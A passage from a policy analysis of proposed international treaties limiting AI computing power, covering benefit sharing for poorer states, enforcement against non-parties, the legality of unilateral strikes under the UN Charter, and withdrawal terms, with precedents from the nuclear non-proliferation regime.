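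The MIRI draft provides only part of this. Members may own AI chips under supervision and can normally buy more, and the Executive Council's members pay the regular budget. But the draft has no article devoted to sharing computing time, and the right to buy chips does not help a country that cannot afford them. Scher and colleagues also mention security as a possible reward, without saying what it would consist of. They note that members could make and hold chips without provoking a protective response from other states. However, that threat comes partly from the treaty itself, and its removal matters little to a country with too few chips for anyone to attack. Such a country would probably benefit more from a promise to help members resist cyberattacks.

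The article on benefits in Miotti's proposed treaty is a single sentence, which would commit each party to work in good faith towards measures to ensure that the benefits of safe AI "are distributed globally". It specifies no sum, provider or deadline. Outsiders would also benefit as much as members, so by the earlier arithmetic the article gives no state a reason to join.

Other proposals give more detail on how to provide the benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a model that the United States and its allies would train together. Users in member countries could access it through a central service, which makes theft and misuse less likely. Alternatively, their governments could receive copies to run at home, which is faster and more efficient. A compute treaty could offer permitted models in the same two ways. *AI Systems as Digital Public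 Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks and donors help pay for computing in low- and middle-income countries, using shared facilities like those of the European Union and Japan. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional banks.

Most of these proposals are meant to promote development, not treaty membership, so drafters would have to add the condition that recipients join. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying benefits to compliance with safety rules. They also warn that sharing may be redundant where the market would spread the benefits anyway, and note that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are already available in most countries. The table shows whether the market would provide each of the main offers anyway.

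| Benefit | Can an outsider get it anyway? |
|---|---|
| Buying and owning AI chips | Not from members |
| Computing time at the market price | Yes, unless members ban rentals to outsiders |
| Free or cheap computing time | No, if members reserve it for one another |
| Existing AI models | Mostly yes |
| New models that members train for medicine or farming | No, unless members publish them |
| Technical help | No, though trained people can move |
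| Help with inspection costs | No, but outsiders do not have these costs |
| Security guarantees | Only by a separate agreement |

### A country with 64 chips

*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, borrows the terms "Compute North" for the countries that hold most advanced chips and "Compute South" for those that must rent from them. A lower-income country in the second group might have 64 H100 chips, 40 at its national university and 24 at a telephone company. Together they would cost about $2 million at the 2025 price.

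Both clusters exceed 16 chips, so if the country joined under the MIRI draft it would have to declare them, update its register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and accept continuous checks on how the chips are used. Running together at the speeds assumed earlier, the 64 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 44 hours, so the university would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any longer training run. The outright ban would hardly affect the country, because its chips would need six months of uninterrupted work to reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold.

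Suppose the country employs ten people to handle all this, at $40,000 each a year, and spends $500,000, spread over five years, to move the chips to one secure site. That comes to $500,000 a year. Keeping one inspector on site around the clock takes about five people, who would add $1 million a year at $200,000 each, including travel and housing. The Executive Council's members might well pay for the inspectors out of the regular budget, but assume at first that the country pays, which brings its total cost to $1.5 million a year. These figures are assumed, and the inspectors' share could fall sharply if remote monitoring becomes reliable.

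Suppose members offer the country the use of 1,000 H100s for a year in one of their inspected data centres. Renting an H100 cost roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, depending on the supplier. At $2.50, the offer is worth $21.9 million.

| Offer | Yearly gain from joining |
|---|---|
| 1,000 chips free to members, who use them fully | $20.4 million |
| The same, but the country can use only a fifth of the time | $2.9 million |
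| 1,000 chips free to every country, member or not | −$1.5 million |
| No free chips; anyone may rent at the market price | −$1.5 million |

The last row describes the current MIRI draft. Outsiders may still rent chips in members' data centres, so a country that only wants to run a health advice service can stay out, pay the market price and avoid the paperwork.

A free allowance of about 70 chips would cover the full $1.5 million, provided the country could use them all. If the Executive Council's members paid for the inspectors, 23 chips would be enough. If the rental price were half as high, the country would need twice as many. Giving 70 chips to each of 100 such countries would cost about $153 million a year, a little less than donors' recent yearly contributions to the ozone fund. Giving each country 1,000 would cost about $2.2 billion a year.

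Members should promise chip-hours rather than a sum of money. The draft lets the Executive Council limit the production of new chips. Such limits would probably raise rental prices, so a fixed sum would buy less and less computing time.

Members would offer benefits to a country that poses so little danger mainly because of what others might do there. A foreign developer could build a large data centre beyond the inspectors' reach, and smugglers could use the country's ports. But if a developer offered the government $20 million a year in taxes and rent for an uninspected site, an allowance of 70 chips would not be enough to persuade it to refuse. Members would then have to rely on keeping chips from reaching the site. The allowance would also make no difference to a rich state that has thousands of chips and hopes to lead the field.

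### When members can switch the benefit off

If a country runs its clinics on computing time provided by other states, those states can cut it off overnight. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to force weaker ones into policies against their interests. Iran's experience shows how long resentment over a withheld benefit can last. In the 1970s, Iran bought a share in Eurodif, a French-led uranium enrichment company. The government that took power in 1979 cancelled most of Iran's nuclear contracts, but when it later asked for uranium, France refused. Iranian officials have cited that refusal ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

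The treaty needs some power to withdraw benefits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that states that violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology, and suggests revoking the licences of chips whose owners break the rules on computing power. The MIRI draft mentions equipment that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. But the United States or China could also threaten to disable chips in an unrelated dispute, such as one over fishing rights. The treaty should therefore list the grounds for cutting off computing time, allow an immediate cut only for a suspected forbidden run, and require several months' notice for anything else. Spreading each country's allowance over data centres in two or more member states would also reduce the risk. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends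 open standards and portable workloads, which would let a clinic move its software to another supplier.

Benefits can also shrink without anyone deciding to punish the recipient, as the ozone fund's next budget suggests. The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries some protection. They hold half the seats on the committee that runs the fund, and a country can report that it cannot comply because the help it received was inadequate. The report suspends the usual non-compliance procedure until the parties decide what to do. A compute treaty could also give developing countries half the seats on its fund's committee. It could excuse a country for submitting its chip register late if promised help had not arrived, but not for carrying out a forbidden training run.

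### Whether sharing spreads dangerous capability

Sharing can give more people access to dangerous systems, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. The risk depends mainly on what the recipient can keep if sharing ends. If a member stops providing computing time, the recipient keeps only what it learned and any models it was allowed to take home. If the recipient leaves the treaty, however, chips installed on its territory remain there, and a chip factory there can make more.

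This conflicts with development policy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes a proposal by Sastry and colleagues for programmes that would help countries in the Global South build and run their own AI computing centres. Many governments would prefer this to borrowing computing time because it makes them less dependent, but that independence also makes it riskier for the treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes the criticism, also made of the nuclear regime, that clubs of advanced states deepen global inequality. Offering only computing time would invite that criticism. A reasonable compromise would be to help countries build centres of a few hundred chips under inspection and to provide anything larger remotely. At the speeds assumed earlier, 200 chips would need about 80 years to match the largest training run known in 2025, though better algorithms would shorten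 that considerably.

### Paying the last states to join

If members pay states to join, each state has a reason to wait for a better offer. The problem is worst when everyone's safety depends on everyone joining. In the assurance game described earlier, each of the ten states gains 20 if all of them limit compute. The tenth state would gain 20 by joining even without payment, but its joining is worth 180 to the other nine, so it could demand a large part of that. Its threat to stay out is partly a bluff, since it would lose its own 20, but the others may pay rather than test it.

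China and India raised the price of the ozone treaty by holding out, but the better terms they won applied to every developing country. Mexico, the first country to ratify, in 1988, could draw on the treaty's fund under the same rules. Offering the same terms to all such members is fairer than a private deal, and it gives members a reason to refuse excessive demands. If nine earlier members are entitled to whatever the tenth gets, an extra $10 million a year for the tenth costs $100 million a year in total.

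A compute treaty could set each country's allowance by a public formula based on income, population and the number of chips it already has. It could also end the first round of allowances on the same date for everyone, so that countries that waited to join would lose part of their allowance. If the round lasted five years, a country that joined three years late would get only two years of free computing.

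A formula would not work for every state. The Netherlands and South Korea are too rich to need an allowance, but the supply controls depend on them, and their companies would lose sales. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that benefit sharing could also appeal to leading AI states that want a larger share of the world market. Members could similarly help suppliers by placing orders for shared computing centres with companies in states that have joined. Those orders would probably replace only a small part of the lost sales, since even 100 countries with 70 chips each would need 7,000 chips in total.

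## Dealing with states that refuse or withdraw

Some governments will stay out despite the benefits of joining and the trade bans on non-members, and some members will regret joining. Suppose the state with 20,000 H100s has refused to join, and its electricity use suggests that it has begun a very large training run. Members must then decide how sure they need to be before they act, who can authorise action, and whether the law permits force.

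### From a question to an air strike

The draft by Scher and colleagues spreads the possible responses over several articles. The table puts them in order and adds the rules of the UN Charter:

| Step | Evidence it needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | A reason to ask | The Executive Council, or any government on its own |
| Consultation | A concern specific enough to answer | Any party, if the non-party agrees to talk |
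| Sanctions | No common standard | Each government under its own law |
| Referral to the Security Council | Enough to persuade nine of 15 members that peace is at risk | Any UN member may refer; any permanent member may veto action |
| Force, under the Charter | An armed attack, or the Council's authorisation | The state under attack, or the Council |
| Force, under the MIRI draft | "Credible evidence" of a superintelligence project | Any single party |

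Much of the evidence would come from parties' intelligence services. Article X encourages parties, without obliging them, to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries. It also encourages them to support one another's "national technical means", such as satellites, when directed at non-parties. Each party must use such means in line with recognised principles of international law. Only parties promise not to conceal their activities from such monitoring.

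Under Article XI, a party that faces a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the party must open the site within 24 hours. A non-party can ignore these deadlines, and its silence proves little because governments have ordinary reasons to keep a military data centre secret.

Members may withhold things they never owed a non-party, such as visas, aid or investment, without showing that it broke any rule. Lawyers call this retorsion. A member that breaks an obligation to the non-party, for example by suspending an air transport agreement, is taking a countermeasure, which the law allows only in response to a wrongful act. A non-party that trains above a cap it never accepted has committed no such act under the treaty. The draft lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans together,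 but a visa ban is much easier to justify than a freeze on another government's money.

The Security Council can order sanctions that override most of these limits, but a case can take a long time to reach it. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. A year later the Board demanded access to Iran's sites but did not refer Iran to the Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). It reported Iran to the Council in September 2026 (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). In those fifteen months, the state with 20,000 chips could have matched the largest training run known in 2025 and completed half of another.

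### What Article XII authorises

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty. The party needs credible evidence that the target is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at superintelligence that violate the draft's limits. The party may then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chip clusters or bomb AI hardware. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes a gradual escalation from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

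The article also requires these actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, although a party may skip the milder steps in an emergency. The acting party must limit harm to civilians where practical, may not use the action to change a regime or annex territory, and must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat has gone. It must also publish a statement naming its targets and its conditions for stopping. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

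The weakest part is that one party can act on its own judgement, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. Because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that its own strike was unnecessary, but any other party that struck the wrong building could not block a finding against it.

### Testing the claim of self-defence

Article XII of the MIRI draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter as its basis. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The Charter makes two main exceptions, for self-defence and for force that the Security Council authorises. A group of states cannot create a third exception by treaty, because the Charter prevails over their other agreements. The word "authorizes" in the draft therefore cannot make a strike on a non-party lawful if the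 strike falls outside Article 51.

The draft assumes that superintelligence anywhere on Earth would threaten every party. Even if that is true, Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an attack. In the scenario that worries MIRI most, the developer loses control of its own system and dies with everyone else, which is more like a reactor accident than an invasion. A government that trained a system to disable its neighbours' defences would be closer to an attacker, but its neighbours would have to show that this was the plan.

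For dangers that do not come from an attack, international law has a separate rule, the plea of necessity. It allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Lawyers often cite the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and that Britain bombed to burn off the oil. But bombing a wreck outside British waters is different from bombing a building in another country. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility also rule out this plea for breaches of the most fundamental norms, which the Commission says include the ban on aggression.

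The next premise is that states may act before an attack comes. Lawyers have disputed this since long before the Charter. In 1837 British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that self-defence is justified only when the need for it is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The United States and Britain hold that the right to forestall an imminent attack survived the Charter. Many other governments read Article 51 literally and reject that view.

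Support is much weaker for attacking to stop a threat that is still developing. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor and argued that it was preventing a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. In 2004 a panel of senior statesmen appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted self-defence against an imminent attack, but concluded that a state facing a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council. The panel feared that allowing one state to strike preventively would mean allowing every state to do so.

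Article XII applies the word "imminently" to the wrong event. Its test is whether a state is about to start work on superintelligence, whereas the legal test is whether an attack is about to happen. An attack could come years after the work starts. If the state with 20,000 chips planned a ten-month training run, its neighbours would have ample time to deliberate.

Some lawyers argue that a threat is imminent when the victim is about to lose its last chance to stop it. This is the best legal argument for Article XII, since people might be unable to control a superintelligence once it exists. But nobody knows what scale of training would produce one, so a government could claim that almost any large training run meets this test.

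The draft requires action to be necessary and proportionate, which matches customary law. But Article 51 of the UN Charter also requires a state to report its self-defence to the Security Council immediately, and the draft requires only a public statement "as soon as security permits". Adding the reporting duty would bring the text closer to the Charter.

The promise not to retaliate has the narrowest reach of all. Parties can make it to one another, though it is hard to imagine the United States keeping it after a Chinese missile hit a data centre in Virginia. A non-party has not agreed to any of the treaty's terms, so a strike on its territory would be an armed attack, and it could defend itself and ask its allies for help. An ally that had joined the treaty would have promised both to defend the target and not to punish the attacker.

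On the prevailing view, a party that bombed a non-party's data centre to stop a training run would break the UN Charter unless the Security Council had authorised the strike. The law on cyber sabotage is less clear, since lawyers disagree about how much damage makes it a use of force. Seizing chips in a member's own port is much easier to justify legally than either.

### Deterrence, pretext and error

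Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty's terms are. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Other treaties leave such threats implicit, but Scher and colleagues prefer to write them down, because a clear threat deters better and a written rule can limit what the attacker does. They also stress that air strikes should come only after diplomacy has failed.

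These are reasonable arguments for clarity, but the precedents show what powerful states do rather than what the law permits. Another precedent, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, had a stronger legal basis than most because Iraq was defying inspections that the Security Council had imposed. Even so, the United States and Britain acted without new authorisation, and Russia and China objected. A written rule can also make pretexts easier. Article XII forbids regime change, but an attacker could present a strike on a rival's best data centres as protection from superintelligence and keep the resulting commercial advantage.

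Honest mistakes are at least as likely. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of weapons stocks that inspectors later found did not exist. Suppose 100 large data centres operate outside the treaty and one of them runs a forbidden project. A method that detects 90 percent of such projects and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites would flag about six sites, five of them innocent. If sites were flagged only when a second, independent method of the same quality gave the same result, about three in four flags would be correct. The draft does not define "credible evidence", and it should at least require confirmation by a second, independent method.

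The danger is greatest when the target has nuclear weapons, because its government may think a strike on its computers is the start of a larger war. A member might estimate a 10 percent chance that the project ends in extinction and a 5 percent chance that a strike starts a nuclear war, and decide to strike. If the target puts the risk from its own project near zero, it would see the strike as unprovoked. Article XII cannot settle that disagreement. Article XII is a realistic threat mainly against states too weak to retaliate, which are also the states that sanctions and chip bans could hurt most.

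### How North Korea left

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council and state what those events are.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after the IAEA had asked to inspect two suspicious sites, and suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the old notice and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Other parties disputed this way of counting the notice period, and they have never agreed on whether North Korea is still a party. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

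The Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea for withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, Resolution 1718 banned sales of major weapons and luxury goods to the country and demanded that it return to the treaty. North Korea tested five more bombs by 2017, and by the end of that year the Council had banned most of its exports and capped its oil imports. The sanctions did great economic damage but did not stop the programme. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

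Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for keeping a former party subject to Protective Actions. It supports only part of their claim, because the Security Council ordered economic measures but did not let any state attack North Korea on its own initiative. They concede that the penalties were too weak. The Council also acted nearly four years after North Korea withdrew, and only once the country had shown that it had a nuclear weapon. A similar delay after a state left a compute treaty would be worse, because the Council could be responding to a finished superintelligence.

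### Iran, still inside the treaty

The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as a model for dealing with a state that defies a treaty. Iran has always denied seeking a bomb and remains a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its case shows how much inspectors can lose when other states use force.

Israel began its strikes on Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA Board found Iran non-compliant, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency replied that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the deal over in November, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

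As of mid-November 2026, IAEA inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the latest war began that February, and the agency could not say whether Iran had diverted nuclear material. Before the 2025 strikes, the agency had counted about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. It no longer knows what has happened to that stock (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions allow, but that talks on monitoring cannot proceed under the threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

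The strikes also strengthened the case in Tehran for leaving. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, has called withdrawal necessary to deter attacks, according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*. But *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) quotes a member of parliament's security committee who warned that leaving would suggest Iran wanted a bomb. On 1 November the foreign minister repeated that Iran upholds its commitments under the treaty. By 23 November parliament had withdrawal bills before it and, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, was waiting for the leadership to decide. If Iran gave notice on 1 December 2026, its withdrawal would take effect on 1 March 2027, and its safeguards agreement would end at the same time.

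A strike on a data centre might have similar results. The members could destroy the chips, but a trained model may fit on a portable drive, and the government would have good reason to hide the next site. Force might work better against AI in one respect, because few countries can replace advanced chips, whereas Iran can build its own centrifuges.

China's position is a further obstacle to Article XII. In November 2026 it joined Iran and Russia in stating that the attacks on Iran's inspected sites violated the UN Charter's ban on force, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, published by Al-Manar, the broadcaster of Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah. China could argue that a secret data centre is different because nobody inspects it. But MIRI needs China to endorse strikes in advance, possibly against friendly countries and on evidence from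 American agencies.

### Leaving the MIRI agreement

Article XV of the MIRI draft borrows the wording about extraordinary events and supreme interests but makes leaving much harder. A withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice, surrender or disable its covered chips and chip-making equipment, and help the coalition certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft does not require the state to explain its reasons, although an explanation could give members an early chance to address them.

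Requiring a state to disable its computers when it withdraws would stop it from building up chips as a member and then leaving with them. But it would also make the right to leave almost useless when a government would most want it. If a member left because a rival was about to build a superintelligence, it would have to disable its own computers while the rival carried on.

Whether a state would join on those terms depends on how likely it thinks it is to want to leave. In the example of ten states, once members reserve their chips for one another, the fifth state gets 13 by joining and 12 by staying out. If it would lose 10 by leaving without its chips, it should join only if it puts the chance of ever leaving below one in ten. If it could keep its chips and would lose only 2 by leaving, it would join at any chance below one in two.

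Strict exit terms also reassure a state that fears others will leave. In the assurance game, a state needs at least a one-in-three chance that all nine others will comply. If strict exit terms raised its confidence in each of them from 85 to 95 percent, the chance that all nine would comply would rise from 23 to 63 percent. The United States and China might accept such terms for this reason, as long as each believed that the other could not escape them. A smaller state that depends on neither would have more reason to hesitate.

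A departing state can stop cooperating before it has disabled all its chips. Suppose a member with 100,000 chips gives notice and starts disabling them in equal monthly batches over a year, but expels the inspectors after three months. It still has 75,000 chips, enough to match the largest training run known in 2025 in about 78 days. The state would have breached the treaty and, under the general law of treaties, would remain responsible for that breach after leaving. The breach might justify countermeasures, but the state would still have usable chips.

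Members therefore need some control over the chips before any state gives notice. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. Another option is to fit every new chip with a lock that needs regular approval from several parties, who could stop approving a state that left. The lock looks safer because the chips would stop by default, so nobody would have to order sabotage in a crisis. But engineers would have to make it very hard to remove, and it would not cover chips made without it. Scher and colleagues also mention putting key data centres in third countries, where others could confiscate them, but the two leading powers are unlikely to accept that for their most sensitive work.

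In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to sell only on condition that they could demand their material and equipment back if the buyer left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar clause in every chip sale would give the seller a legal claim to the chips if the buyer left an AI treaty, though a determined government could ignore it.

### Shorter notice and a planned end

Finke's paper, written for a 2026 workshop on AI governance, recommends four months' notice of withdrawal instead of twelve. Its scenario is a non-party that acquires enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once could leave the treaty in time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, since 72 percent of the notice periods in a sample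 of 86 agreements were at least that long.

The two proposals give opposite answers because Scher and colleagues want to keep a departing state from racing at all, while Finke wants a member to be able to race if an outsider catches up. A right to race again may persuade a wary government to join, but it also gives every other member a reason to prepare for the treaty's collapse. Finke's timing also depends on a limit close to the size of current leading training runs. Under the MIRI draft's much lower cap, the state with 20,000 chips would pass the limit in about 14 hours, which is shorter than any realistic notice period.

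Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not necessarily keep members in the treaty either. Finke cites Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, under which a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. When North Korea tried to leave a human rights covenant with no withdrawal clause in 1997, the United Nations replied that North Korea needed every party's consent. A member could instead claim a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, and Finke thinks the rise of a capable non-party might qualify. That seems doubtful, because the parties must not have foreseen the change, and anyone negotiating a compute limit today would foresee that a capable non-party could emerge.

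A planned end date gives governments another way to leave a treaty. Finke recommends a first term of five years, with a possible two-year extension, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration and anticipates that the halt may need to last for decades. A government that would refuse to give up the race indefinitely might accept five years, and a member that disliked the treaty could wait for it to expire instead of breaking it.

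But developers can also prepare for a fixed date. Finke notes that companies that expected no renewal would spend the last years preparing to expand, and could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. Outsiders would have less reason to join late, since a state that signed in the fourth year would influence little more than the renewal. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, even a non-party with 1,000 chips could match the largest model of 2025 within the first term.

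Finke suggests raising the limit in steps as safety research meets agreed conditions, which would avoid a single deadline. The organisation could, for example, allow a tenfold larger training run and consider another increase only after checking the results. Members would have to agree on what counts as progress in safety, and companies would push for easy tests. But a government tempted to leave would have to weigh the loss of its chips against a modest increase that it might soon get anyway as a member.
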